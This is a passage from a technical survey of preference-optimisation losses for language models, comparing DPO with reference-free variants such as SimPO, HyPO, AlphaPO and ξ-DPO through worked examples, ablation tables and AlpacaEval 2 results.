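DPO's weight depends only on how much the margin has grown. When the first pair's margin has risen from −3 to −1, y_l is still the more likely output, but DPO's weight has fallen to 0.119. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction" and consider it a defect.

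Whether it is a defect depends on why y_w had the lower likelihood. One common reason is length, because each extra token lowers an answer's likelihood. The reference-free loss can rank a long preferred answer first only by making up for this reduction, and Meng and colleagues warn that this inflates the probabilities of long sequences and can make the model degenerate. In DPO, the extra tokens lower the likelihood under both the trained model and the reference model, so their effect largely cancels. On held-out answers, Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between length and average log-probability per token was 0.82 after training with a reference-free loss on whole-output likelihoods, and 0.59 after DPO.

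Liu and colleagues separated this correction from the reference model's other effects by replacing π_ref(y | x) with the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the output without seeing the prompt. This reference reflects an output's length and fluency but not how well it answers the question. The trained model's answers had an average length of 389, so this reference removed more than 90% of the extra length that the reference-free loss produces relative to DPO. The model scored 13.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between the scores of those two losses. The comparison is imperfect because the reference-free run used a very different β.

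DPO separated preferred from dispreferred answers more clearly in the probability of the special token that ends an answer. The reference-free loss gave this token more extreme probabilities in general, which led to the longer outputs.

A misranked pair may also have the wrong label. If the annotator made a mistake and the reference model gives the better answer the higher likelihood, the reference-free loss concentrates on a pair that training should ignore. DPO initially gives that pair the same weight as any other.

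### Reward and likelihood can rank a pair differently

DPO's implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still gives y_l the higher likelihood. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that the trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, comparing average log-likelihood per token. They regard this as a mismatch between training and use, because the policy generates text without the reference model.

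DPO trains on whole-output likelihoods rather than averages, so differences in length could explain part of this disagreement. But Liu and colleagues find a similar gap with the policy's own probabilities for outputs. The table gives their results for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model, with accuracy measured on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

| β | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by likelihood | AlpacaEval 2 score |
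|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

A smaller β makes the targets γ_ref smaller, so the two rankings agree more often. But quality was highest when likelihood ranked about 60% of pairs correctly, and it fell sharply when that figure reached 70%. With the reference-free loss, likelihood ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly, and quality was also below DPO's best result.

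A model can write well while misranking pairs of answers. Suppose a prompt has 900 good answers with a probability of 0.001 each and 10 bad ones with a probability of 0.01 each. The model assigns every bad answer a higher likelihood than any good one, but it still writes a good answer nine times out of ten. This is because the quality of sampled answers depends on the total probability of good answers, which here is 0.9.

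The ranking matters more when a program searches for the most likely output, as in beam search, or uses likelihood to choose from a fixed list. Meng and colleagues justify their reward partly by these uses, and describe average log-likelihood as approximately the quantity that guides generation. For AlpacaEval 2, however, they sampled answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9. Sampling at temperatures below 1 favours likely tokens, but it doesn't search for the answer with the highest average likelihood. So although DPO's reward can rank answers differently from likelihood, this is weak evidence that DPO produces worse text.

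### Reference mismatch

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, make a related criticism of DPO for image generators. Their models are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. They use the term reference mismatch for a large, systematic gap between what the reference model finds likely and what the preference data contain, and distinguish two cases:

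- In **reference-chosen mismatch**, the reference model gives the preferred images far lower likelihoods than the dispreferred ones. This could happen if annotators want pixel art from a model that normally produces realistic images.
- In **reference-rejected mismatch**, the reference model gives the dispreferred images far lower likelihoods, so it already ranks the pairs correctly.

In the notation used here, they argue that minimising the DPO loss leads to

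E[log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] > E[log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. They describe the right-hand side as a margin defined by a KL divergence, but it is only an average log-ratio. A KL divergence compares two distributions on the same outputs, whereas this expression compares two outputs under the same distribution. The difference matters because a KL divergence cannot be negative. If the right-hand side were one, reference-chosen mismatch could not occur.

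The argument about reference-chosen mismatch does not depend on the KL interpretation. When the right-hand side is negative, the policy can satisfy the inequality and still give the dispreferred images higher likelihoods, as when the margin in the earlier table rises from −3 to −1. But DPO does not stop training on a pair once it satisfies the inequality. When the two images are equally likely, DPO's weight is σ(γ_ref), which is 0.119 for a target of −2 and 0.0025 for a target of −6. A mild mismatch therefore slows DPO, while a severe one can nearly stop it before it reverses the ranking. Lowering β should help because it shrinks the targets proportionally, but Hong and colleagues report that lower values did not solve the problem on cartoon images.

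Their argument about reference-rejected mismatch is less convincing. They suggest that DPO has little left to learn when the reference model already ranks the pairs correctly. But DPO gives these pairs the same initial weight of 1/2 as all others, and can reduce its loss on them only by widening their margins further.

The reference-free loss may leave the policy unchanged where DPO would change it. In the example with 80% of votes for A, suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.1. The policy then starts with odds of 4 to 1, which is already the reference-free optimum. Votes for A make up 80% of the data and have a weight of 0.2, while votes for B make up 20% and have a weight of 0.8, so their effects cancel. Under DPO both kinds of vote start with a weight of 0.5, so the more numerous votes for A have the larger effect and the odds rise towards 16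 to 1. If MaPO, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, does better than DPO on such data, other features of its loss must be at least part of the cause.

### Strength and choice of the reference model

The scores in the table above also show how sensitive DPO is to β. Liu and colleagues found that the best value was 0.01 for Mistral 7B and 0.02 for Tulu 2 7B, a model based on Llama 2, whereas earlier training recipes for both models used 0.1. Halving β from its best value to 0.01 left the Tulu model with a score of 7.9, below the 8.5 it had before DPO, and at 0.005 its output degenerated.

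This is partly because DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on whole outputs. A moderate change in an output's likelihood can hide a huge change at a few tokens. As β fell, the trained model gave more tokens very different probabilities from the reference model's. Among common tokens, the one that ends an answer lost the most probability, and outputs grew longer.

The reference model does not have to be the checkpoint that training starts from. Liu and colleagues also used two stronger models as references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.4. The table gives the best score over all values of β for each combination.

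| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it was related to the model being trained. Mistral 7B did best with a reference built on the same base model, and Tulu did best with one from the Llama family. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need to be similar, but two successes and two failures are too few to show what kind of similarity matters.

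With a suitable stronger reference, the best β rose to 1. The targets then contain information that the starting checkpoint lacks, because γ_ref reflects how a better model ranks the two outputs. A larger β gives this information more influence relative to the annotators' preferences. Mistral 7B ended at 20.3, almost exactly its reference's score, so DPO may largely have been copying the stronger model. The reference model can have a different vocabulary from the model being trained, as with Tulu and Llama 3, because DPO needs only the reference model's log-likelihood for each complete output.

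### Constant and blended targets

If γ_ref were the same for every pair, DPO would be a reference-free loss with a constant target margin. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that γ_ref is roughly constant when the reference model generated both outputs. They tracked the difference log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) while training Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and found that it stayed within a relatively narrow range. They conclude that the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin rather than strongly control the policy's distribution.

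However, they averaged their measurements over batches, which hides differences between pairs. With 64 independent pairs in a batch, the averages would vary an eighth as much as the individual values. Yuan and colleagues measured individual pairs from UltraFeedback using models based on Llama 3 8B. Even with a SimPO-trained model as the reference, about 45% of the pairs had a negative reference margin. A constant therefore cannot reproduce the targets, which are positive for some pairs and negative for others.

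In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) found that adding a constant positive target margin, which helps SimPO, made DPO perform steadily worse as the margin grew. They infer that the margin in SimPO substitutes for a reference model whose average log-likelihood per token is higher for y_w than for y_l by the same amount in every pair. Such a model can exist if each prompt has only one pair, but not if annotators rank three answers A, B and C in that order and all three pairs are in the data, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two gaps.

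They then blended the two kinds of target. With length-normalised likelihoods, the target becomes α · γ_ref + (1 − α) · γ, so α = 0 gives SimPO and α = 1 gives length-normalised DPO. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an intermediate α did better than either extreme, raising the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.3% for length-normalised DPO to 47.5%. But a SimPO model that they tuned separately reached 48.4%, so it is unclear whether blending is better than removing the reference model altogether.

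*AlphaDPO*, by Wu and colleagues, also gives each pair its own target. It starts with SimPO's constant and adds a term proportional to how far the policy has moved beyond the reference model on that pair (βm − γ_ref), rescaled across the dataset. Wu and colleagues present DPO as the case α = 1, but a high reference likelihood for y_w lowers the target in AlphaDPO and raises it in DPO.

Developers can also use several reference models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each reference. Minimising this sum can give a different result from averaging the references' targets. In the example with 80% of votes for A, if the two reference models from the first table are weighted equally, their targets average to zero, which would give odds of 4 to 1, but the sum of the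 losses is lowest at about 7 to 1.

### Targets that change with the pair or during training

HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, uses the reference model only where it ranks the pair correctly, and replaces negative values of γ_ref with zero. Each pair therefore gets the more demanding of the DPO and reference-free targets. In a run with otherwise identical settings, the HyPO model ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly by likelihood, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The main benchmark results also use a stronger reference model and an extra constant margin. HyPO's average lead over DPO on Llama 3 models was 8.9 points with these two additions and a little over half that without them.

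The change causes a problem when annotators disagree, because votes for A and B then have different targets. In the second row of the first table, where the reference model favours B by 4 to 1, HyPO's optimal odds are about 3.3 to 1, which matches neither the annotators' odds nor DPO's adjustment of the reference model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may also amplify labelling mistakes, since it restores a strong training signal on pairs where the reference model was right and the annotator was wrong.

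Another approach updates the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces TR-DPO, which either gradually blends the policy's parameters into the reference model or copies the policy over it after a fixed number of steps. Each copy resets DPO's weight on every pair to 1/2. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, TR-DPO outperformed DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate in all four settings, and SimPO in the two that used Llama 3.

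If each round of training reaches its optimum on the same preferences, and the resulting policy becomes the next reference model, the DPO formula gives a policy after k rounds proportional to π_ref · exp(kr/β). A single run with β/k has the same optimum. In the 80% example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and become 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 over three rounds. Updating the reference model therefore relaxes the original constraint in stages. Real training stops well before each optimum, so the staged version can follow a different path from a single run with a small β.

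Errors in the preferences accumulate in the same way. If faulty labels favour the worse of two answers by 60% to 40%, one round multiplies its odds by 1.5, and five rounds multiply them by about 7.6. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which addresses this kind of iterative training, warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference model is no longer a reliable anchor. Using new data in each round avoids counting the same labels repeatedly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes one such method, sDPO, which splits the preference data into parts and updates the reference model as it trains on them in turn.

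*Pre-DPO* (2025) instead trains the original checkpoint against a reference model that has already been through preference optimisation, so the initial weights differ from pair to pair. If preference optimisation raised the reference model's margin on a pair by 20, DPO at β = 0.1 starts with a weight of 0.881 on that pair. If it lowered the margin by 20, the weight is 0.119. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reference model learned, unlike the reference-free loss, which concentrates on pairs that the policy currently gets wrong.

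This method improved both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, including when computing budgets were equal, but it requires training an additional model first. When the researchers split the preference data in half, a reference model trained on the same half as the policy worked better than one trained on the other half. They attribute this to the first reference model providing more accurate information about how the policy could improve on those pairs.

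## SimPO: average likelihood and a target margin

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes two changes to the reference-free loss. It divides each log-likelihood by the output's number of tokens, |y|, and it subtracts a constant γ, the target margin:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

The implicit reward is therefore β times the average log-probability per token. Averaging removes the penalty that a summed log-likelihood puts on long answers. For example, if every token has a log-probability of −1, the average is −1 at any length. Dividing by length also changes the scale of β. For a 200-token answer, β = 2 in SimPO multiplies the summed log-likelihood by 0.01, which is close to the β values that worked best for DPO in the previous section.

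Let m be the average log-probability of y_w minus that of y_l. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the slope of the loss in m as −βσ(γ − βm), so the weight on a pair is σ(γ − βm). Raising γ keeps this weight high for longer as m grows, even on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The weight is still 1/2 when m reaches γ/β and approaches zero only as m grows further, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) states that the loss stops pushing m higher at γ/β.

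The ratio γ/β is easier to interpret than γ because it is a gap in log-probability per token. For the weight to fall to 1/2, a typical token of y_w must be e^(γ/β) times as probable as a typical token of y_l. The table gives the values that Meng and colleagues chose by tuning.

| Model in training | β | γ | γ/β | e^(γ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
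| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better preference labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the "Base" models themselves on public data before training them on UltraFeedback. The "Instruct" models are finished chat models that Mistral and Meta released. For each Instruct model, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the preference pair.

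### One pair under both losses

Suppose y_w has 20 tokens and a log-likelihood of −24, up from −26 under the reference model. The dispreferred output y_l has 10 tokens and a log-likelihood of −10, down from −9. With β = 0.1, the difference of implicit rewards in DPO is

0.1 · ((−24 + 26) − (−10 + 9)) = 0.3

and the loss is 0.55. The average log-probabilities are −1.2 for y_w and −1.0 for y_l, so SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 gives

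2 · (−1.2 + 1.0) − 1 = −1.4

and a loss of 1.62. DPO treats the pair as ranked correctly and SimPO treats it as badly wrong.

DPO and SimPO disagree because DPO measures how much training has changed the likelihoods of the two responses, while SimPO compares their current average likelihoods per token. Training has raised the log-probability of y_w by 2 and lowered that of y_l by 1, which counts as progress under DPO. But a typical token of y_w is still less probable than a typical token of y_l, and SimPO requires it to be more probable by a factor of about 1.6. The next table separates the causes by changing one part of the loss at a time. The number inside σ is the reward difference minus the target.

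| Loss | Reward difference under π | Target | Inside σ | Loss value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Reference-free, β = 0.1 | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 1.62 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| SimPO with γ = 0, β = 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| SimPO with γ = 1, β = 2 | −0.4 | 1 | −1.4 | 1.62 |

Length normalisation alone hardly matters to the disagreement, since DPO gives almost the same loss with it as without it. What matters is the target. The reference model ranked this pair the wrong way round, so its target γ_ref is negative, and SimPO puts a positive constant in its place. (The plain reference-free loss matches SimPO's only by coincidence. Its −1.4 comes mostly from the ten extra tokens in y_w.)

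Normalisation changes how the update is spread over tokens. DPO scales the gradient of every token's log-probability by the same factor, β times the pair's weight, which is 0.043 here. The 20 tokens of y_w therefore receive twice as much in total as the 10 tokens of y_l. SimPO also divides each token's factor by the length of its output, which gives 0.080 for each token of y_w and 0.160 for each token of y_l, so the totals are equal. Meng and colleagues see this as an advantage, because long outputs can otherwise dominate training.

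*When and What to Teach* (2026) applies the SimPO loss to agents that carry out tasks on websites, and averages the log-probability over the agent's turns rather than over tokens. This corrects for the number of turns but not for their length in tokens, so an action that takes many tokens to write can still lower the average.

### Why the Bradley-Terry derivation gives neither addition

In the maximum-entropy derivation, the term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both outputs. Dividing by length turns it into β log Z(x)/|y|, which no longer cancels when the outputs differ in length. The average log-probability is therefore not the reward of any policy that solves the maximum-entropy problem.

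One can instead assume that annotators' scores follow the average log-probability. This has the odd consequence that any particular long answer is less likely than an equally good short one, because SimPO gives both the same average log-probability per token. The model need not give mostly short answers, however, because there are far more long answers than short ones. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with 10 tokens and B with 20, and annotators are indifferent between them. With γ = 0, the loss is lowest when the two averages are equal, which requires π(B) = π(A)². Since the probabilities sum to one, A gets 0.618 and B gets 0.382, whereas the unnormalised loss would give each 0.5.

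The target margin breaks a more basic rule of the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A must sum to one. With γ = 1 and equal rewards, each chance is σ(−1) = 0.269, so they sum to only 0.538. Meng and colleagues compare γ to the "home advantage" that statisticians add to the Bradley-Terry model for sports, but the home team is known before the match, while SimPO always gives the handicap to the output the annotator chose, which is known only after the comparison.

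The formula makes more sense if ties are possible. Li and colleagues mention the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that allows for them. In that model, the probability of a win is exactly σ(r_w − r_l − γ), and the missing 46% in the example is the probability of a tie. The usual preference datasets record no ties, however, so fitting this formula to them exaggerates the annotators' preferences. If 73% of annotators choose one output, the best-fitting reward difference is 1 without a margin and about 1.65 with γ = 1. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1.65 would correspond to a preference of 84%.

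The case for both additions therefore rests mainly on experiments. Meng and colleagues took the idea of a margin from classifiers, which often generalise better when they are trained to keep a clear gap between the classes.

### What the 2024 ablations found

Meng and colleagues tested each addition by removing it and scoring the resulting model on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark's judge tends to favour long answers, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for this.

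On Mistral-Base, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%, which fell to 11.9% without length normalisation and to 16.8% with γ = 0. On Mistral-Instruct, the rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% without normalisation, but only to 30.9% with γ = 0. This 1.2-point drop is too small to mean much, as the standard deviation of the raw win rate was 1.4 points. A small drop is also consistent with the tuning results, since the best γ for Mistral-Instruct was already close to zero.

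Without normalisation, the models produced long, repetitive text. Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 1,868 to 2,345 for Mistral-Base but fell from 2,193 to 2,067 for Mistral-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, answers became more than 20% longer for both models.

Likelihoods on held-out answers show the cause more directly. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO left this correlation roughly the same as in the fine-tuned model before preference training. When the preferred answer in a training pair was shorter, the model trained without normalisation gave it a lower average log-probability than the dispreferred answer.

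As γ increased, the policy ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the best γ. The average log-likelihood of preferred outputs also fell, and the reward differences spread out more widely. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall in win rate for a loss closely related to SimPO, and answers that grew longer as γ increased.

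### Separating normalisation from the missing reference model

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways at once, so its results alone cannot show which difference matters. Length normalisation doesn't require giving up the reference model, and Meng and colleagues also trained length-normalised DPO, which applies it to the log-likelihoods under both models:

L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

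The SimPO paper also tests DPO with a target margin. The table shows these results alongside the ablations, as length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Reference model | Length normalisation | Target margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (DPO) | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
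| No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No (SimPO) | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

On Mistral-Base, adding normalisation to DPO closes nearly all of the gap to SimPO. Removing the reference model from the normalised loss lowers the score by 4.2 points, and adding the target margin raises it by 4.7. From this column, one would conclude that normalisation helps and that a constant margin can reasonably replace a reference model.

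The pattern is reversed in the Mistral-Instruct column. Normalisation lowers DPO's score from 26.8 to 21.7, and removing the reference model from the normalised loss raises it by 9.2 points. Here, removing the reference model appears to be SimPO's main advantage, and the margin contributes little.

Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The preference pairs for Mistral-Base have a strong length bias, whereas the preferred and dispreferred answers for Mistral-Instruct are similar in length. That explains why normalisation would have no effect on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it would lower DPO's score by 5 points. Tuning may be part of the reason, because normalisation changes the useful range of β by a factor of several hundred. In the RainbowPO experiments described in the previous section, SimPO's lead over length-normalised DPO was smaller, at about 4 points. Normalisation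 has spread beyond reference-free losses. Gupta and colleagues credit SimPO with inspiring its use in Tulu, a family of openly documented training recipes.

### Why β and γ are hard to tune

In SimPO, β affects both the size of the updates and which pairs receive them. With γ = 0, the slope of the loss for a correctly ranked pair with m = 0.5 is 0.38 at β = 5 but only 0.07 at β = 10. For a misranked pair with m = −0.5, it rises from 4.6 to 9.9. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe this as a hidden filter, because a large β removes well-ranked pairs from training. Adding a target margin partly undoes the filtering. At β = 10, raising γ from 0 to 3 increases the slope for the well-ranked pair from 0.07 to 1.2.

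They argue that the right γ also depends on the data. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two types of preference pairs and found that results with "low-gap" pairs, whose two outputs have similar rewards, were much more sensitive to γ. With these pairs, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 3.2% at γ = 6. With "high-gap" pairs, it stayed between 30.2% and 31.5% for the same values.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because β was 2 for the low-gap pairs and 10 for the high-gap ones. At γ = 6, the per-token gap γ/β was therefore 3 for the low-gap pairs and 0.6 for the high-gap ones. A gap of 3 requires a typical token of y_w to be 20 times as probable as a typical token of y_l, and training toward a gap that large might ruin a model on any data. The experiment does show why a γ that works with one β can fail with another.

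### Targets that vary from pair to pair

A constant γ sets the same target gap whether one answer is slightly or vastly better than the other. Several later losses replace it with a target for each pair. In AlphaDPO, described in the previous section, Wu and colleagues add to γ a term for the policy's movement beyond the reference model. They standardise that movement to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, then multiply it by a constant α. With α = 0.2 and γ = 1, a pair two standard deviations above the mean has a target of 1.4, and one two standard deviations below has a target of 0.6. AlphaDPO treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise any growth in the margin would also raise the target and be partly cancelled. The method needs the reference model again, so it loses SimPO's memory saving.

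*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu et al., 2025) proposes γ-PO, which can set the targets without a reference model. The paper gives the example of a question about relieving work stress. The preference between an answer that suggests hiking at weekends and one that suggests stretching during breaks is close to arbitrary, but the preference for hiking over getting drunk is clear. γ-PO aims to give pairs with a near-arbitrary preference a smaller target and pairs with a clear preference a larger one.

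γ-PO chooses the targets γ_i by minimising the average of −log σ(d_i − γ_i), where d_i is the pair's current gap in implicit rewards, plus a penalty on unequal targets. The penalty is a constant τ times the KL divergence between the targets, normalised to sum to 1, and the uniform distribution. Lowering a target reduces the first term at the rate σ(γ_i − d_i), which is highest where d_i is small, so γ-PO mostly lowers the targets of pairs with a small gap. If it lowers the target from 1 to 0.8 on a pair with a gap of 0.2, the pair's weight, σ(γ_i − d_i), falls from 0.69 to 0.65. If it raises the target to 1.2 on a pair with a gap of 3, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.14.

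A narrow gap is ambiguous because d_i comes from the policy, not from the annotators. It may mean that the two answers are about equally good, or that the policy has not yet learned to separate them, and γ-PO reduces the weight in both cases.

Sun and colleagues also present a theorem that γ-PO acts like label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, and that ε is larger for ambiguous pairs. Their formula contradicts this for pairs that the policy ranks correctly. For these pairs, ε has the same sign as the change in the target, so a reduced target gives a negative ε, which is the opposite of smoothing. With d_i = 0.5 and a target lowered from 1 to 0.9, the formula gives ε ≈ −0.09. The formula also relies on an approximation that requires the change in the target to be much smaller than d_i, and this condition fails for the most ambiguous pairs.

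The γ-PO experiments with wrong labels are also less favourable to the method than they seem. With the original labels, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 31.2% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained using SimPO with γ-PO, and 29.3% using plain SimPO. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the scores to 25.9% and 24.5%. γ-PO scored higher in both cases but was not more robust to wrong labels, since it lost 5.3 points and plain SimPO lost 4.8. It added about 0.5% to SimPO's training time.

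LMPO, the loss that Li and colleagues propose, sets its targets by a different principle. It adds to a constant target a multiple of

(1 − p_w) · (1 − (p_w − p_l)⁵)

after standardising this quantity in the same way as AlphaDPO. Here p_w and p_l are typical token probabilities adjusted for length. The fifth power makes the second factor almost irrelevant: even when p_w exceeds p_l by 0.5, the factor is 0.97. The target is therefore large mainly when the preferred output is improbable, whereas AlphaDPO and γ-PO raise it where the policy is already ahead.

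The length adjustment multiplies each average log-probability by the pair's mean length divided by the output's own length. In the worked pair, this changes −1.2 to −0.9 for the longer y_w and −1.0 to −1.5 for y_l. When the preferred output is longer, p_w rises and the target falls, so LMPO gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. On AlpacaEval 2, this reduced average answer length from 1,803 with SimPO to 1,351 with LMPO for Mistral-Base, and from 2,350 to 1,881 for Mistral-Instruct. Length-controlled win rates rose from 17.7% to 20.9% for Mistral-Base and were almost unchanged for Mistral-Instruct. But the SimPO figures come from a replication by Li and colleagues, and the original SimPO score for Mistral-Base, 21.5%, is higher than LMPO's.

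### Changing the shape of the reward

AlphaPO keeps the constant target and replaces the logarithm in the reward. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to AlphaDPO.) Write q for the typical token probability, π(y | x)^(1/|y|). The SimPO reward is β log q, and AlphaPO uses

r = β(1 − q^(−α))/α

As α approaches 0, this becomes β log q. At α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/q), which falls steeply as q approaches 0, and at α = −1 it is β(q − 1), which is linear in q.

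The next table shows how strongly training pushes the average log-probability of each output, up for y_w and down for y_l, with β = 2 and γ = 1. The misranked pair, from the worked example, has averages of −1.2 for y_w and −1.0 for y_l. The well-ranked pair has averages of −1.0 for y_w and −2.0 for y_l.

| α | Misranked pair: y_w | Misranked pair: y_l | Well-ranked pair: y_w | Well-ranked pair: y_l |
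|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.11 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 5.98 | 4.90 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

A positive α shifts training towards misranked pairs, and on those pairs it pushes y_w up harder than it pushes y_l down. This matters because the two outputs often share much of their wording, so pushing y_l down also lowers y_w. Gupta and colleagues prove, for training on a single pair, that y_w becomes more likely if the push on it is strong enough relative to the push on y_l. On well-ranked pairs, a large α nearly stops training, which limits how far the gap can grow.

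In the experiments, a slightly positive α worked best. In f-DPO, an earlier method that used the same family of rewards without length normalisation, no value of α worked better than the ordinary logarithm. Normalisation may matter because it keeps the factor q^(−α) small. With α = 0.25 and an average log-probability of −1, the factor is 1.28, whereas using the likelihood of a whole 200-token output would give e⁵⁰.

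ξ-DPO, a 2026 successor to SimPO, departs further from the Bradley-Terry model. Writing a_w and a_l for the two average log-probabilities, Fan and colleagues minimise

L = LeakyReLU(ξ − (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l|)²

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. In the worked pair it is −0.2/2.2, or −0.09. The loss falls to zero when the ratio reaches the target ξ and stays near zero beyond it, whereas SimPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Fan and colleagues call the change from one loss to the other an equivalent transformation, but this difference gives them different optima.

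The target gap now scales with how far a_w is below zero. With ξ = 0.35, a_l must be about twice as far below zero as a_w, so the gap must be 1.08 per token if a_w is −1 but only 0.32 if a_w is −0.3. Fan and colleagues set ξ by computing the ratio for every training pair before training and taking a high percentile. They use the 95th when a strong reward model labelled the data and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. This rule replaces a search over β and γ, although they tested it on only four chat datasets and one database-query task. Within a dataset, small changes to the percentile had little effect. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving from the 95th to the 90th lowered the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 56.4%.

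The one-sided shape of the loss was essential. Removing LeakyReLU made the squared loss pull pairs beyond the target back towards it, and the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the model's 24.0% before training.

### How much the variants improve on SimPO

Most of these methods have results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on similar preference data, which allows a rough comparison. Each cell gives SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the variant's. The columns show which reward model labelled the pairs, PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM.

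| Method | Source of the scores | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | Fan and colleagues | 43.8 → 46.6 | 55.6 → 58.7 |
| ξ-DPO | Fan and colleagues | 43.8 → 47.1 | 55.6 → 57.5 |
| AlphaPO | Gupta and colleagues | 42.1 → 45.4 | 51.7 → 53.0 |
| γ-PO | Sun and colleagues | – | 54.3 → 55.4 |
| LMPO | Li and colleagues | 43.9 → 43.7 | – |

The gains reach about 3 points, but SimPO's score varies between papers by almost as much with PairRM labels and by more with ArmoRM labels. Meng and colleagues originally reported 44.7% with PairRM and 53.7% with ArmoRM. Even before preference training, the Llama 3 model scores 24.0% in one paper, 26.0% in another and 28.2% in a third. Sun and colleagues note that results depend on the version of the evaluation software, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

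In within-paper comparisons, AlphaDPO, γ-PO and ξ-DPO beat SimPO on the length-controlled measure for every model. AlphaPO's lead on that measure shrinks to 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B, a stronger model from Google (74.1% against 73.7%), and its raw win rate there is lower than SimPO's. AlphaDPO, AlphaPO and γ-PO each add a parameter to tune, and according to Gupta and colleagues, SimPO's developers select their final models by win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Selecting models this way gives a method with an extra parameter more chances to score well on the same 805 questions. ξ-DPO is less open to this objection because its percentile rule leaves little to tune, and it improved on tuned SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points across four settings.

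## Adding a likelihood term for the preferred output: CPO, ORPO and earlier losses

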